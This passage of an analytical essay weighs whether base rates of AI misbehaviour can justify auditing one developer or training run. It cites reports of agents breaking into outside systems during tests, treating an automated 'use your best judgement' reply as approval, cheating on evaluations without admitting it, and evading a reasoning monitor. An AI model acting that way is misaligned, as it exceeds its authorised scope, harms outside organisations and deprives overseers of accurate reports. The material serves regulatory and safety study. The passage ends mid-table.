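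The 21% rate is a reasonable guide for giving Mythos 5 a similar challenge under similar conditions, and it is high enough to justify watching the run as it happens. It is not a good basis for predicting how the model behaves on ordinary tasks such as tidying a spreadsheet. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

### One pair of models, opposite rankings

In September 2026 AISI published results from a simulation that touched no live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, Sol, and none for the older GPT-5.5. The cyber classifiers were again off. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.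 It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

AISI's main doubt about these figures is that a model may notice it is in a simulation, which could bias the rate in either direction. A model might attack more freely if it concludes that nobody can get hurt, or behave better if it concludes that someone is testing it.

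In OpenAI's own tests, the two models rank the other way round. The company based one test on lessons from an incident, described below, at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test checks whether a model goes beyond its authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in the public product, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks.

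| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulation: completed an unsanctioned attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's test: exceeded authorised targets | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI's coding tasks: flags for more serious misbehaviour | | About half as many as Sol |

All three results could be correct. A model may do well on a test based on a past failure and still fail in a new way. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Astra therefore has no single rate of misbehaviour, just as Hájek would say that a boiler has no unconditional probability of leaking. Someone could make Astra look safe or dangerous by choosing which test to quote, as a fitter could with a boiler by choosing its reference class.

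The coding tasks are the closest of the three to everyday work. But a comparison alone doesn't give a base rate, since "half as many" could mean one flag instead of two in 50 tasks or in 50,000.

A small change in conditions can greatly change a model's behaviour. In experiments, Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's behaviour from the record of an incident in which it had entered outside systems, starting at points near its harmful actions. The model never stopped when it had no reminder of which systems were in scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. These rates come from replays of one incident, so they measure the effect of a reminder, not how often such incidents happen.

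Anthropic also built a new test that had no solution within the rules. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs in AISI's challenge. Two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing to in about 30%. This suggests that the newer models behave better in this situation. Estimating everyday risk also requires knowing how often the situation arises.

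### How many models misbehave?

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study in which it placed 16 models from several developers in scenarios where harmful behaviour would help a model reach its goal. Such a study can show that a behaviour occurs in more than one company's models. But the researchers designed the scenarios to elicit the behaviour, and developers have since released several newer generations of models.

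A more recent comparison is AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a goal through an action outside the task's scope or rules. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), five models each had 475 runs on hacking tasks, and all five attempted to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

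"All five" sounds more alarming than the rates per run, but it depends heavily on how many runs each model had. A model that cheats in 1% of runs has about a 99% chance of cheating at least once in 475 independent runs (1 − 0.99⁴⁷⁵), but only about a 9% chance in nine runs. Almost any model will misbehave at least once given enough runs, so the share of models that misbehave means little without the number of runs.

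The hazard is also defined much more broadly than in AISI's August report. Looking up a solution on the internet counts as cheating if the task forbids it, and so does attacking the wrong computer. In the port inspections, 60% found some deficiency, but about 4% led to a detention. Similarly, a 12.6% rate of attempted cheating doesn't imply an equal rate of behavior that would harm an outsider.

AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in the records, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. Asking the models themselves would have been less reliable, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. A survey that relied on AI systems' own accounts would therefore underestimate the rates.

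If a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic gets a high score on a hacking test, these figures are a good reason to check the records for cheating before believing the score. AISI already reviews those records by hand for the results it publishes.

The inference to other developers is weaker, because all five models came from those two companies. If we picked two developers at random and both had models that cheat, the true share of such developers could still plausibly be as low as 22%, since at that share the chance of both having such models is about 5% (0.22 × 0.22). But these two were not a random sample. AISI gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements with the large developers, as Country News notes, so the companies that cooperate most are more likely to appear in its results. AISI also found no clear link between how capable a model is and how much it cheats. It thinks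 the details of each developer's training matter a good deal, which is a reason not to assume that one rate applies to every frontier developer.

### How the incidents came to light

There is no survey of developers as a class. The evidence is a series of incidents from 2026, which people discovered in different ways.

In the best-known case, Hugging Face disclosed in July that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal hacking test. In September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website for Medicare statistics and accessed non-public files.

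Anthropic found its cases by searching old records. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations during hacking tests. In August, while collecting records for an independent investigation by METR, a research organisation, it realised that its first search had missed some tests with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

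AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester announced further cases on the same day as AISI.

Each of these discoveries depended on a victim noticing, a developer searching or a tester happening to monitor the right thing, and none came from a random inspection. The number of known incidents at a developer therefore partly reflects how hard people have looked. If regulators counted every disclosure against the company that made it, developers could improve their records by searching less.

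A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, but it may also have failed to find them or kept them private. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 50% chance of having had such an incident in the past year, and that a developer with an incident finds and publishes it 30% of the time. After a year of silence, the probability is:

(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 0.35 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 41%

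The lack of reports has lowered the probability only from 50% to 41%. If outsiders searched all the developer's records with a method that finds 90% of incidents, and reported none, the probability would fall to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. A clean record is good evidence only if someone was likely to find and report the problem.

Some people judge whole groups of developers without any such search. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* claims that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than American ones. That may be true, but the article gives no rate that could serve as a base rate for any particular Chinese developer.

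### One in 23,500 or one in 69 million?

Even after a thorough search, the rate depends on what goes in the denominator. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of agents at work) from hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents comprising six runs, a rate of 1 in 23,500.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million. Although this counts one more run than before, the rate is nearly 3,000 times lower.

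A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for closer review. Most of the others probably gave the model no opportunity to enter an outside system, so including them makes the hazard look rarer, just as counting houses without gas would make leaking boilers look rarer. For a developer that has accidentally left a hacking test connected to the internet, the useful denominator is the number of runs in which Claude was in that position, which may be well below 141,000.

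The wider search still suggests that incidents of this severity are concentrated in hacking tests, but its count of them may be too low. Anthropic checked whether some of its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the three incidents disclosed in July. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The 481-million search did find that incident again, so it didn't have the same failure, but a search can't be fully tested on cases its designers already know.

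### Four incidents at one contractor

All four Anthropic incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. In each, the instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Four of the seven runs attacked the same target in the same test. Because of this overlap, the seven runs are not seven separate pieces of evidence about AI models.

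Statisticians can estimate how much information such related cases contain. If any two of k cases have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for unrelated cases and 1 for cases that always turn out alike, then for estimating a rate they are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose that five developers' results have a correlation of 0.5 with each other (both numbers are invented). Together they provide as much evidence as about 1.7 independent developers would (5 ÷ 3). Adding more developers hardly helps, because at this correlation they can never provide more evidence than 2 independent developers. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero. Developers hire outside firms to build tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. In AISI's incident,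 the two companies' models also faced the same challenge with the same flaws.

Dependence makes the overall rate less certain, but it can make one incident more informative about a particular developer. As with the MD-11 bearings, the best class is the one whose members share the cause. If another company used the same partner to build its hacking tests, Anthropic's incidents would be a strong reason to check those tests. They would be much weaker evidence about a company whose test computers have no physical connection to the internet.

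In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment about 1% of the time.

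If the faulty connection were the whole explanation, the class to inspect would be tests built by that partner. If the model's tendencies also matter, the class includes other tests of the same model. AISI's incident with Mythos 5 is some evidence that they do, because it happened in a different organisation's test. Anthropic still believes that none of its own incidents would have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

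### What carries over to ordinary use, and to the next model

Most of these rates come from runs without the safeguards that public users encounter. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The rates therefore probably overstate the danger of a model in public use, at least for incidents of this kind.

Rates measured with safeguards off are more relevant to what happens inside a developer, because companies and testers routinely switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do. AISI warns that harm may come from capable agents in internal research as well as from people who misuse public models. Someone deciding whether to audit a developer's hacking tests should give these rates more weight than someone deciding whether to let a chatbot answer customers' emails.

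Any such rate also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before an AISI test result in early December. The Paris MoU can combine three years of inspections because many of the same ships remain in a fleet, but three years of results for one AI developer would mix several generations of models.

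Rates also don't change in a consistent direction from one model to the next. The rate rose from 6.3% for Sol to 29.2% for Astra in AISI's simulation, but fell from about 80% for Mythos 5 to 30% for its successor in Anthropic's test. An auditor who has only the old model's rate should therefore use a wide range for the new model's rate, even if the old rate comes from hundreds of runs.

The harm from each case may also change. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's most difficult simulated network in all 12 attempts, whereas Sol had failed every time. If a newer model goes out of bounds equally often but succeeds more often when it does, the hazard rate per run stays the same while the average harm per case rises. In the cost formulas, this increase in harm lowers the base rate at which an inspection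 becomes worthwhile.

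## Can class rates justify auditing one AI developer?

Suppose a regulator wants to audit one frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The company has reported no incidents, and nobody has complained about it. The regulator's only grounds are that AI agents from the company's competitors broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

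An auditor would look for a weakness in the company's controls that could let an agent do serious harm. Such a weakness is different from misbehaviour in a single test run, and nobody has measured how many developers have one. The known incidents suggest that the share isn't small. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the European commissioner Henna Virkkunen has cited losses of control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at organisations that test models.

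Outsiders can't easily replace this impression with evidence about the company itself, because they can't see its test records or how its staff use unreleased models. The company may not have the full picture either. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said in November that developers are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that the European Commission learned of some incidents from the press. If the possible harm is very large, a regulator who waits for evidence against this developer may get it too late to prevent that harm.

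In the cost formulas, the case for an audit depends heavily on the size of the harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that an audit costs $5 million, including the developer's staff time, and finds 60% of serious weaknesses, and that a weakness nobody fixes does $500 million of harm on average. Ignoring false alarms and the cost of repairs, the audit is worthwhile if the probability that this developer has such a weakness exceeds 5 ÷ (0.6 × 500), or about 1.7%. A regulator who thinks one developer in five has a serious weakness and a regulator who thinks it is one in twenty would therefore both decide to audit.

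None of the incidents in the previous section is known to have done harm on that scale, so the $500 million average has to come from rare disasters. A 1 in 200 chance of a $100 billion disaster would be enough. If a sceptic puts the chance at 1 in 20,000, the average harm is only $5 million, and the audit isn't worthwhile at any base rate. If one developer in five has a weakness, the audit pays for itself once the average harm exceeds about $42 million, so people who disagree about disasters should argue about whether the average is above or below that figure.

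### Why this developer?

The same argument applies to every developer the regulator knows equally little about, so, as with the boilers, the base rate gives no reason to choose one over another. If the regulator cites competitors' incidents, those incidents are a stronger reason to audit the competitors than to audit this developer.

The natural reply is to audit every AI developer that trains the most capable models. A fitter may not have time to inspect 1,000 boilers, but there are only a few such companies. Auditing all of them would also provide the missing base rate, the share of developers with serious weaknesses.

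There may be too few qualified people to audit every developer. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. Governments are short of staff too. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the European Union employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If auditors can examine only three of ten developers a year, a rota or a lottery can decide which three.

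### Do one company's incidents count against another?

A developer might answer that its models and safeguards differ from those of other developers. The evidence partly supports this, since rates of misbehaviour have varied greatly even between successive models from one company.

Class rates for weaknesses in controls may apply better to a single developer, because companies share some of the causes, such as relying on outside firms to build tests. An auditor can start by checking for these causes. If the developer shows that one is absent, that part of the case for the audit no longer holds.

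Because the threshold is low, the audit can be justified even if the regulator doubts that the base rate among competitors applies fully to this developer. If the regulator puts that rate at 20% and applies only a tenth of it to the developer, the resulting 2% is still just above 1.7%. It would not justify a much more intrusive audit that cost $50 million and had the same sensitivity, which would need a probability of about 17%.

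### Secrets and staff time

An auditor may see a developer's training methods, unreleased models and unrepaired security flaws, and each person with access adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an audit has a 1% chance of causing a leak that costs $200 million. This adds $2 million to the audit's expected cost and raises the threshold from 1.7% to 2.3%. A 10% chance of a leak raises the threshold to 8.3%, so the auditor's security can matter more than the fee.

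Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits of large developers and tries to protect secrets. It gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, but lets the developer make them work on its premises and restrict their copying and note-taking. These limits may lower both the risk of a leak and the audit's sensitivity. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Talking to auditors takes staff time, so a developer that limits these conversations may get a cheaper audit that finds less.

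Secrecy also affects who sees the findings. Illinois requires the developer to publish the auditor's report but lets it first remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security. The developer must keep the full report, but the state has a right only to the redacted version. A better compromise would be to show the full report to a few officials under a duty of confidence, who could check whether the redactions protected secrets or hid embarrassing results.

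### A general risk as a pretext

An official could cite the general risk of AI to justify auditing a company when the real aim was to punish it for criticising the government or to look for evidence of something unrelated. Auditors would probably find something wrong at any large company they examined thoroughly, so their findings would not show whether the official had an improper motive.

The best protection is a neutral plan, which should also set in advance what the audit covers and how officials may use the findings. In Illinois, every company that meets the definition must hire an auditor each year, so no official chooses which companies to audit.

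The developer picks its own auditor. The Illinois law bars them from having a financial interest in each other and bans payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Regulators could check how often serious incidents follow a clean audit, much as the Paris MoU rates the organisations that survey ships. With so few developers, though, it would take years to learn much.

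### How current rules choose whom to examine

A rule may apply to a developer because the developer belongs to a class, because it ranks high for risk, or because there is specific evidence about it. Other arrangements depend on the developer's consent.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Every large frontier developer | Membership |
| California SB 53 | Every frontier developer | Membership, but for disclosure only |
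| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors and the developers that hire them | Consent |
| EU safety requests, August 2026 | Unnamed developers of advanced models | Membership, or an unpublished ranking |
| EU training-data requests, August 2026 | More than 30 companies | Evidence about the firm |
| EU questions, November 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Evidence about the firm |
| US trade commission's probe | Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers | Apparently membership |
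| White House accord | Six companies | Consent |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Consent |

Illinois was the first US state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. They cover companies that have trained a sufficiently large model and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, one of which is that the developer follow its own published safety framework. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation.

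From 2029, Illinois will also publish yearly figures on serious incidents, but it will remove the companies' names, so nobody will be able to use the figures to rank developers. They may leave out break-ins like those of 2026, because an incident generally counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe.

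California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). All frontier developers must report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but none has to undergo an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies ways to verify their claims.

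Two laws signed in September 2026 regulate the auditors California would need for that verification. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognising expert "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), but if someone sues over harm, a court can consider an audit that meets the state's standards, which gives developers some reason to volunteer. AB 1405 sets up a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether AI companies' internal controls comply with state law, and they must meet rules on independence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

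Voluntary audits will probably give too low a base rate of serious weaknesses among AI developers, because companies that expect a bad result have the least reason to volunteer.

### From general questions to two companies

Until August 2026, the European Commission could test the most advanced models only if companies offered access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes one such offer from OpenAI, and four or five meetings with Anthropic that had not yet led to an offer. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand information and access, and to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

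Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for documents and other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk of that kind. An alert is evidence about a particular model, but Article 92 mentions alerts only as a leading reason for an evaluation. The Commission could probably evaluate a model without one if the model belongs to the class the law treats as posing systemic risk.

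Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, though Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported them on 26 August. The Commission sent one set to more than 30 companies because each had not published a summary of its training data and had not joined informal talks about compliance. In the other set, it asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot check whether it treated similar developers alike.

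In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The Commission had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report. In November, Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible later step, though some headlines called the requests an investigation.

On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions. According to ECO, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. The Commission is now clearly acting on evidence about these firms. But a count from the two companies with the best-known incidents will not show how common such incidents are. The Commission could put the same questions to every frontier developer, including those that have reported nothing. The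 class rate is a good reason to do so, because answering questions takes much less work than an audit.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, since some think it applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could not use the Act to check a developer's tests before an agent escaped, which is when a class-based audit would be most useful.

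### An American probe and two sets of promises

In September 2026 a US Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reported that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so the FTC seems to have originally investigated these companies because they belong to the industry. Under *Morton Salt*, the agency can demand documents without suspecting any particular company.

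The White House accord, which President Trump and six companies signed the same month, promises internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court.

Anthropic has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Krywko reports that they would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove sensitive material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators who share an office with the staff may become reluctant to criticise them. Developers can also be selective about the access they consent to. Martino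 Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that, a few days before making the promise, Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI ahead of release.

None of these measures uses a published risk ranking like the one for ships. Building one would be hard while developers measure risk in different ways. In tests of dangerous abilities, for example, OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. A company that counted refusals as failures would make a similar model look less dangerous. Martino Lena proposes that regulators keep a public list of the points where developers make such choices and require developers to explain each one, which would make developers easier to compare.

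### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should focus on the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, and not on individual models. A company might come under the rules because it spends a great deal on AI research and development, for example. Much of the danger depends on how a company tests its models, guards its secrets and uses AI internally, and a rule that looks only at a model's technical features can miss this. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the Carnegie report.)

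The proposal works well for auditing a developer's controls. A developer may replace its models several times a year, but much of its security staff and testing practice will remain, so last year's audit is still partly relevant. The proposal also makes the developer the unit of the base rate, which avoids treating a rate per run as a rate per company.

One objection is that spending is an imperfect sign of danger. A small company might build a dangerous model cheaply or adapt someone else's, while a large one might spend billions on harmless products. The Illinois law has the same gap because it requires audits only of companies with high revenues. Regulators could cover small companies by adding a test based on what their models can do, but they would then have to measure models again.

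The class of AI developers is also very small. Suppose auditors examine ten developers and find no serious weakness in any of them. Even if the audits miss nothing and the ten developers are independent of one another, the rate of serious weaknesses that applies to an eleventh could plausibly be as high as 26%.

### Could inspectors enter without a warrant?

None of these state laws authorizes officials to enter a developer's offices. If a future American law did, its defenders might argue that AI is a closely regulated industry, so officials could inspect a developer without a warrant.

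The AI industry's short history of regulation counts against allowing such an audit, but it might not be decisive. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Supreme Court said it would be absurd to consider only how long an industry has been regulated, and gave the example of nuclear power, a new industry with enormous potential dangers. In *Patel*, the Court contrasted hotels with industries that pose a clear and significant risk to the public. AI developers that warn of catastrophe would find it hard to argue that their industry poses no such risk.

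The content of the rules is a bigger obstacle. In *Patel* the Court held that ordinary licensing and record-keeping duties did not make hotels closely regulated, and most state duties on AI developers still concern disclosure, so a court would probably refuse the exception today. It might decide differently if Congress created a detailed licensing system with regular inspections, but that system would still have to limit the inspectors' choice of whom to visit.

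The question may matter less than it seems, because an agency with a neutral plan can get a warrant without evidence against the developer, and it can demand records without entering the premises. Entry without notice helps mainly when a company might destroy evidence.

### Which audits the class rate supports

The class rate most clearly supports asking every developer a few questions, such as how many incidents it has had and how it searched for them. It also supports checking for causes that developers share. An auditor could check each hacking test for an accidental internet connection, and plant known incidents in the records to see whether the developer's search finds them.

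Reading records at random would be a poor substitute. If break-ins were as common at another developer as in Anthropic's first search (1 in 23,500 transcripts), a random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have only about a 35% chance of including a break-in. The auditor would need to read about 70,000 for a 95% chance.

A full audit of one developer's controls is also reasonable if the possible harm is large enough and either every similar developer faces the same audit or this one is chosen by lottery or rotation. The class rate cannot justify a fine or a ban on releasing a model, because those measures would require a finding about the developer itself.

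More intrusive measures, such as placing evaluators inside an unwilling company for months, need stronger grounds. Developers' responses to the first questions may provide them. If most developers explain how they searched for incidents and one refuses, the refusal is some evidence about that developer, although the developer may only be protecting secrets. A search that misses most of the planted incidents is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the company's clean record is little reason to believe no incidents occurred.

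## Can class rates justify auditing one training run?

Someone auditing a developer can examine controls that stay in place from one model to the next. A training run is harder to audit in advance, because nobody can test the model before it exists. The run may produce a model that deceives people or exceeds its instructions. Agents may also escape from the developer's computers during training.

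Nobody has measured how often training runs go wrong in either way. The rates in the earlier sections are for test runs or finished models. To put a run in a risky class before it starts, a regulator has to use what the developer already knows about it, such as its size, its data, the behaviour it rewards and the tools it gives the model.

### Counting operations

Current laws classify models by the size of their training runs, measured in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that speed, 1,000 chips would take about a year to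 reach the EU threshold and ten years to reach California's.

Heim and Koessler favour this measure partly because it is practical. A developer can estimate a run's compute before training starts, and the company that supplies the computing power can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Developers can't easily avoid the threshold by using less compute, because that usually makes the model less capable. The measure also spares small companies, since large amounts of compute are expensive.

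They also argue that compute is a sign of risk. Larger runs generally produce more capable models, which more people will rely on and which can do more damage if they misbehave. But this argument mostly concerns the size of the harm. It doesn't show that large runs go wrong more often, and AISI's tests found no clear link between capability and cheating. A run's size can still help justify an audit, because when the potential harm is greater, an inspection is worthwhile at a lower base rate.

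Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models regulators should hear about and examine. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and argues that it should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

One objection to compute thresholds is that training methods keep improving. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year (an invented rate). A model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in two years, so an equally capable model would fall below the EU threshold. Meanwhile, the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, so more and more runs exceed a fixed threshold. They think regulators may have reason to raise or lower the threshold.

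A small run can also lead to a dangerous model. Developers improve models after pre-training, the main phase of training, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. A model pre-trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could then perform like one pre-trained with 10²⁵ or more, even though the improvements barely added to its operation count.

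A developer might also split a run into stages and count each separately. The EU prevents this by adding up the operations used for pre-training, for generating artificial data and for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. But the run that most worried OpenAI in August 2026 was a later stage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. A regulator who counted only pre-training would have had no separate figure for that run.

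In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) explains that lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers can measure perplexity during a run, so a run could enter a stricter class partway through. Perplexity would also reflect ability gained through more efficient training, which regulators miss when they count operations. However, developers measure perplexity on different data, and a model that reasons in writing before it answers can become more capable without its perplexity falling. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged both problems. Perplexity also still measures ability, and a capable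 model may be well behaved.

### Can the training data predict misbehaviour?

Data, rewards and tools are more closely connected to the causes of misbehaviour. A model may learn to cheat from examples of cheating, or because a badly designed reward reinforces cheating. Its tools then determine how much damage it can do.

It is hard to judge how a dataset will affect a model by reading the data. Fine-tuning a model on examples with one narrow flaw can make it misbehave in many other ways. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether forecasters can predict such effects before training. Each of its more than 5,000 questions names a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or flattery. The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make that failure clearly more common.

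The researchers then found the answers by fine-tuning the models and giving each one 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of failure. Every question had one misaligned option. In one, a user proposes to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option praises the plan. The researchers counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose such options significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and by a wider margin than harmless fine-tuning would usually cause.

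Leading AI models predicted these results poorly when the researchers asked them directly. In a more successful method, an AI model first samples the dataset and reports any harmful patterns. The method then scores how consistently the data push towards the failure in question, and how strongly they push towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula combines these scores with the base rate of the failure in earlier fine-tuning runs and the model's own tendency before training. The forecast therefore uses both a class rate and evidence about the particular run, much as a fitter might combine the 2% with a report on the valve.

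Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to results from 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using datasets not used in the fitting. The failure emerged in 95 of 426 cases, or 22%. Given one case where it emerged and one where it did not, the method assigns the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. On a test set balanced so that the failure emerged in half the cases, the method was right 69.7% of the time. If it makes both kinds of error equally often, the chance of failure is about 40% when the method gives a warning and about 11% when it does not, compared with 22% overall. A warning would then be a good reason to examine the data more closely or test the model early, but not to conclude that the run will fail.

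The 22% is a share of combinations of model, dataset and failure, and the researchers built many of the datasets to cause failures, so it is not a base rate for real training runs. They also used only 1,000 examples per dataset and did not test reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI held back. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a real collection of chats, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but a test with longer conversations showed no clear benefit.

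Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to go ahead without permission. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. The company seems to have thought different later training could produce a better model. If so, all runs from one base model are too broad a class, and a regulator should also ask what each run rewards.

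Access to tools is easier to check. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. A run with such access belongs in a riskier class, at least for the hazard of an agent escaping.

### What would an auditor examine, and when?

An audit of a run can begin before the model exists and continue as it changes:

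| When | What the auditor examines | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
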